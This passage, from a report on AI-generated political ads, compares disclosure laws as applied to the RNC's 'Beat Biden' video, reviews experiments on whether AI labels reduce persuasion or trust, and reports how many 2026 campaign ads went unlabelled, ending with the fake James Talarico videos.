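| Fraudulent misrepresentation, as Public Citizen reads it | No, for the same reason | Perhaps where Biden appears or speaks | Only if prominent enough |
| FCC proposal | No, unless a station broadcast it | Yes, any AI content counts | No, the station must make an announcement |
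| Google's and Meta's rules | Only as a paid ad | Yes, if they look realistic | Uncertain |
| Typical state deepfake law | Doubtful, and the ad came too early | Mostly no | Varies by state |

The ad inspired Clarke's bill, in the first row, but the bill would probably not have covered the video if the RNC uploaded it to YouTube and Twitter without paying for placement. The bill would apply only to ads that already need a source disclaimer, which might include a copy on the RNC's own website. Morelle's bill may close this gap. According to PRIA's summary, which does not mention a placement fee, it covers internet ads that expressly call for a candidate's defeat, and the title "Beat Biden" very likely does that.

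Public Citizen's proposal has a different gap. The group acknowledged that its rule could apply only to candidates and their agents, and the RNC was neither. The AI Ads Act would remove that limit, but it probably still would not cover most of the ad, because the RNC released the video under its own name and did not claim to act for Biden. The most likely exception is the opening "my fellow Americans", which might be covered if the RNC cloned Biden's voice and a court accepted that a deepfake speaks "for" its subject.

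Most state laws would not have applied to the ad because it came out too early. Many apply only near an election, often for the last 60 or 90 days according to FiftyPlusOne, and the RNC released its video 560 days before the 2024 vote. It is also uncertain how far states can regulate ads about federal candidates. Even without these problems, a law limited to fakes that a reasonable viewer would take for a real record of a real person would hardly apply to images of a closed bank or an invasion of Taiwan. The victory party scene does show real people, but in April 2023 a reasonable viewer would have known that the 2024 election hadn't happened yet.

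The ad's label would have caused problems under several rules. It seems to have stayed on screen far longer than the four seconds in Clarke's bill, but its letters were almost certainly smaller than the captions, and no account of the ad mentions a spoken notice. The RNC would have missed the bill's safe harbour and had to argue that its small white text was conspicuous anyway. The wording could also have been a problem, because California now requires the sentence "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". A committee under that law could not use "Built entirely with AI imagery" instead.

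## Do AI labels on political ads work, and do campaigns use them?

An AI label could tell viewers that AI was used, weaken the ad's message, or change what viewers think of the sponsor. One effect can occur without the others, since a viewer can believe the label and still be persuaded by the ad. In experiments, people who notice a label learn that AI was used, but labels weaken the message only slightly, if at all, and sometimes slightly reduce trust in the sponsor. Most of the AI ads that researchers found in the 2026 midterm campaign had no label.

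### Does a label weaken the message?

The best evidence that AI labels may not make a message less persuasive comes from Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the arguments. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the argument.

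The arguments shifted support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label were 0.11 points more supportive than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label could plausibly have reduced the arguments' effect by up to a fifth, but the best estimate is no reduction. Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the text, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

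A written policy argument is very different from an attack video, though. Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people had firm views, and the arguments relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which may be credible whoever wrote them. "Beat Biden" offered no evidence, and most of its viewers already had an opinion of Biden. Images also persuade differently from text, because a realistic picture looks like proof that something happened, and a label can show viewers that it isn't.

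*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans each saw a social media post with a misleading AI-made image that had circulated online. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small shift that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. A "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, the largest drop, 0.34, came from a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people.

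Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. That matters for political videos, which often depend on supporters to spread them. People can share a picture they know is fake because it is funny or makes an opponent look bad.

The posts in these experiments made false claims about things that had supposedly happened, so the results apply less well to the imagined future in "Beat Biden".

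### What does a label do to the sponsor?

The New York University experiment with invented county candidates tested these labels on about 1,000 people, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Participants saw ads with the label required by Michigan, the one required by Florida, or no label. Scott Brennen, who led the study, told Marketplace that labels made people rate the candidate behind the ad as less appealing and less trustworthy, but that the effects were "pretty small". The drop came from people judging candidates of their own party or of no stated party. Ratings of the other party's candidates were already so low that they had little room to fall.

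Brennen was surprised that labeling an attack ad lowered ratings of the candidate making the attack but left ratings of the target unchanged. If the same held for "Beat Biden", a more visible label would have hurt the RNC a little, mainly among Republicans, and would not have helped Biden. But participants knew almost nothing about the invented candidates beyond the ads, so their opinions were probably much easier to change than opinions of a sitting president or a national party.

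The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested a video ad for an invented mayoral candidate, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The researchers made one version without AI and another, with the same script, in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. They showed each version with and without a label saying that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad, and recorded viewers' reactions moment by moment. Approval fell sharply when the label appeared, even on the version made without AI. The article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the drop, and the association's members have an interest in lighter rules, so the direction of the result is more useful than the claim that the drop was sharp.

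The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) rejects the argument that labels themselves damage trust. In its view, people trust a labeled ad less because the content is misleading, and the label only reveals this. That could well be true of a deceptive deepfake, but it doesn't explain why a label also hurt an ad made without AI. That label was false, however, and viewers who were told that an honest ad might have been "manipulated" reacted sensibly to bad information. A label that said AI had only cleaned up the sound might have hurt the candidate much less.

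*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports a general dislike of AI in campaigns across three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. In a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey, people rated candidates as less authentic and less trustworthy after seeing an AI disclosure. Campaigns therefore have a reason to leave the label off or make it hard to see.

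### Size and wording

Many viewers in the New York University study did not notice the labels, which Brennen thought partly explained the small effects. The consultants' study found the same problem with small type, while larger type measurably reduced trust. The AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood*, a summary of the research, acknowledges that voters sometimes don't see the labels. A sponsor who wants to comply while losing as little trust as possible will therefore choose the smallest type allowed. None of these experiments tested the RNC's small white text, but they give good reason to doubt that most viewers read it.

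The wording of a label also matters. Michigan's label says that someone "manipulated" the video by "technical means" and that it shows speech or conduct that did not occur, but it doesn't mention AI. Florida's says that generative AI created the video in whole or in part, but not that the events shown are false. People who saw the Michigan label tended to guess that the makers had used ordinary video editing, much like people who saw no label.

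The RNC's label, "Built entirely with AI imagery", was closer to Florida's approach. Michigan's wording might reduce belief more, judging by the results for "Manipulated" in Wittenberg and colleagues, but it would be an odd description of an election that had not yet taken place. Perhaps no single sentence suits both an imagined invasion and a fake confession. Participants in the New York University study still preferred a label on every use of AI, or a ban on deceptive uses, to requiring labels only on deceptive content, the approach most states have taken.

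### How many AI ads carry a label?

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published three counts of AI ads during the 2026 campaign. It released the first in May (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) and the second in September (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The third covers ads up to 11 October, and Rogelberg (2026) reported its details in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

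| Count published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads without an AI label | Ads from Republican or allied sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% | 81% |

The group detected less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. In its May release, it called the tracking "a new line of analysis", so its search for 2024 ads may have been less thorough. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, also warned that missing data and poor disclosure made AI use in that election hard to measure. Still, researchers are unlikely to have overlooked anything close to $137 million of AI ads in 2024. Consultants were also reporting rapid growth by March 2026 in AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence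 in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 of the association's members.

The Wesleyan researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for ads with AI labels and watching for deepfakes. By September their staff were also flagging ads that looked AI-made, which the team then checked. These methods miss a lot, so the totals are minimums. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said his team could catch an obvious fake, such as an ad showing a Republican candidate in Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back, but would miss subtler uses. An AI-made handshake in place of stock footage, for example, could easily pass unnoticed.

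The list probably overrepresents labelled ads. A label makes an AI ad easy to find, but an unlabelled ad gets onto the list only if a journalist or researcher recognises the AI. The true unlabelled share of all AI ads is therefore probably higher than 70%.

For the same reason, the rise from 52% to 69% doesn't prove that campaigns became less open over the summer. The staff had only just begun reviewing ads in May, and their reviews would mostly have added unlabelled ads. In September, unlabelled ads made up 69% of the list but 78% of the spending, so on average they were more expensive than the labelled ones. Many of them broke no law, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the missing labels on the patchwork of state rules.

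Republican sponsors accounted for 88% of the money in the October count, more than their overall lead in ad spending would explain. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts spending in US Senate races over the previous two weeks at $267 million for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats, a Republican share of about 58%. Travis Ridout, another director, attributed the gap to a friendlier attitude to AI among Republican leaders and voters. He also thought an ad might influence people even when they recognised it as AI.

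### What about ordinary campaign material?

Paid ads are only a small part of what campaigns publish. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), a University of Washington study, began with 12,977 candidates who ran for office between 2023 and 2025. The researchers collected text and images from those candidates' websites, emails and X posts where they could find them. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to identify AI-written text and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to identify AI-made images. They did not analyse video, so they would not have counted an ad like "Beat Biden".

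The detectors flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. The researchers manually checked 505 X posts with flagged images and found no AI label from the candidate or the platform on any of them. Among thousands of campaign websites, they found one that disclosed AI content.

The image detector made many mistakes, however. The researchers tested it on 340 images that an earlier study had classified, half of them as AI-made. Their error figures imply that it missed about 56 of the 170 AI images and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real ones, or roughly one in ten. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images in total, so its false alarm rate must have been lower there, but many of the 505 flagged images could still have been real pictures that needed no label. Even if half of them were, the researchers would have found no labels on about 250 AI images, so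 the conclusion that candidates rarely label them seems sound.

The study's findings on state laws are much weaker. Its abstract reports no measurable difference in AI use between candidates in states with and without such laws, while its introduction reports modestly lower use in federal races. Both statements match the results tables. On a scale of roughly 0 (no detected AI content) to 1 (only AI content), the difference was −0.018 for all candidates (95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023). For federal candidates alone, it was −0.035 (−0.064 to −0.005), an interval that excludes zero.

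The federal result is weak evidence. The method compares candidates in the same state before and after a law took effect, but 938 of the 956 federal candidates the study set out to cover ran in 2024, so very few of them can provide that comparison. A separate analysis in the same paper found a difference in the opposite direction, with slightly more AI content from candidates under either label laws or prohibitions. Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that the differences don't show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

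A more basic limitation is that the analysis measures how much AI content candidates produced, not whether they labelled it. A campaign could follow a label law and use just as much AI as before, so the results can't show whether these laws achieve their main purpose.

### The fake James Talarico

In 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which had released the Schumer deepfake the year before, published a video in which a realistic AI-generated version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, reads out posts from X. PolitiFact found that the posts were real but the clips of him reading them were fabricated. The video has a faint "AI GENERATED" notice.

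The biggest change from "Beat Biden" is that the Talarico video shows a realistic likeness of the candidate speaking at length. It also lacks the "what if" captions of the RNC's ad, so a viewer who misses the notice could easily conclude that Talarico had proudly recited his old posts on camera.

The label has hardly improved, although viewers now need more information from it. It is still small and faint, and its two words don't specify which part of the video is fake. Viewers who notice it could wrongly decide that the real posts are fake too. Wittenberg and colleagues describe a similar effect in earlier research on news headlines, where an "AI-generated" label made people doubt true stories because they assumed that AI had invented everything. A notice saying "Real posts, AI-generated video" would have been more useful and not much longer.

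Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, went further in an ad that showed an AI-made Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender. Rogelberg reported that Paxton's campaign invented the speech, so the ad faked Talarico's words as well as his performance. Talarico responded that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race".

An earlier Paxton video, which showed his primary opponent John Cornyn dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett, did carry an AI label, but only at the end, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Viewers who stopped early would have missed it, whereas the RNC's label seems to have stayed on screen throughout. But the dancing video needed a label less, because the stiff movements and faceless people in the background made it fairly obvious that it was fake.

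Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, and groups were publishing AI ads about Talarico months earlier. PolitiFact reported that ads from one of these groups, Citizens for Sanity, had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by 22 June. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that by the time the ban applies, "a lot of the damage is already going to have been done".
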